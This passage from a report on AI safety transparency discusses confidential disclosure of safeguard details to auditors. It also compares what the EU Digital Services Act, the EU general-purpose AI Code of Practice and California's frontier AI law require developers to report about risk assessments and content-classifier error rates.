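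Companies can give auditors the full details in confidence. The safeguards section of the Astra card is a public summary of an internal report that also contains information that could help attackers. OpenAI withheld its three detailed biological threat scenarios from the public but showed them to selected third parties for feedback. This is better than no outside review, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, and the public has to trust that the reviewers saw enough. An auditor's conclusion is worth more if the auditor can publish it without the company's approval and list what the company did not share. Companies can also describe what they have removed, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does in a section on the scope of its redactions.

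### What the law requires

Current rules in the European Union and California require much less detail than the reporting table. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring error rates. It requires all but small online services to publish the accuracy indicators mentioned earlier and the possible rate of error at least once a year. The largest platforms must also break the accuracy figures down by language. The Act doesn't require a breakdown by severity, so an operator could comply by reporting an average that hides how much severe content it misses.

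The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and update the report if they have reason to think its case for safety no longer holds. They also publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out details whose publication would weaken the safeguards.

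California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summaries must include the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the redactions and explain the reasons for them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

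Neither the code nor the California law sets a format for classifier results or requires a catch rate for the most severe content. Both are aimed at companies that develop models, so a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and puts its own classifier in front of it may have no duty under either to report what that classifier misses.
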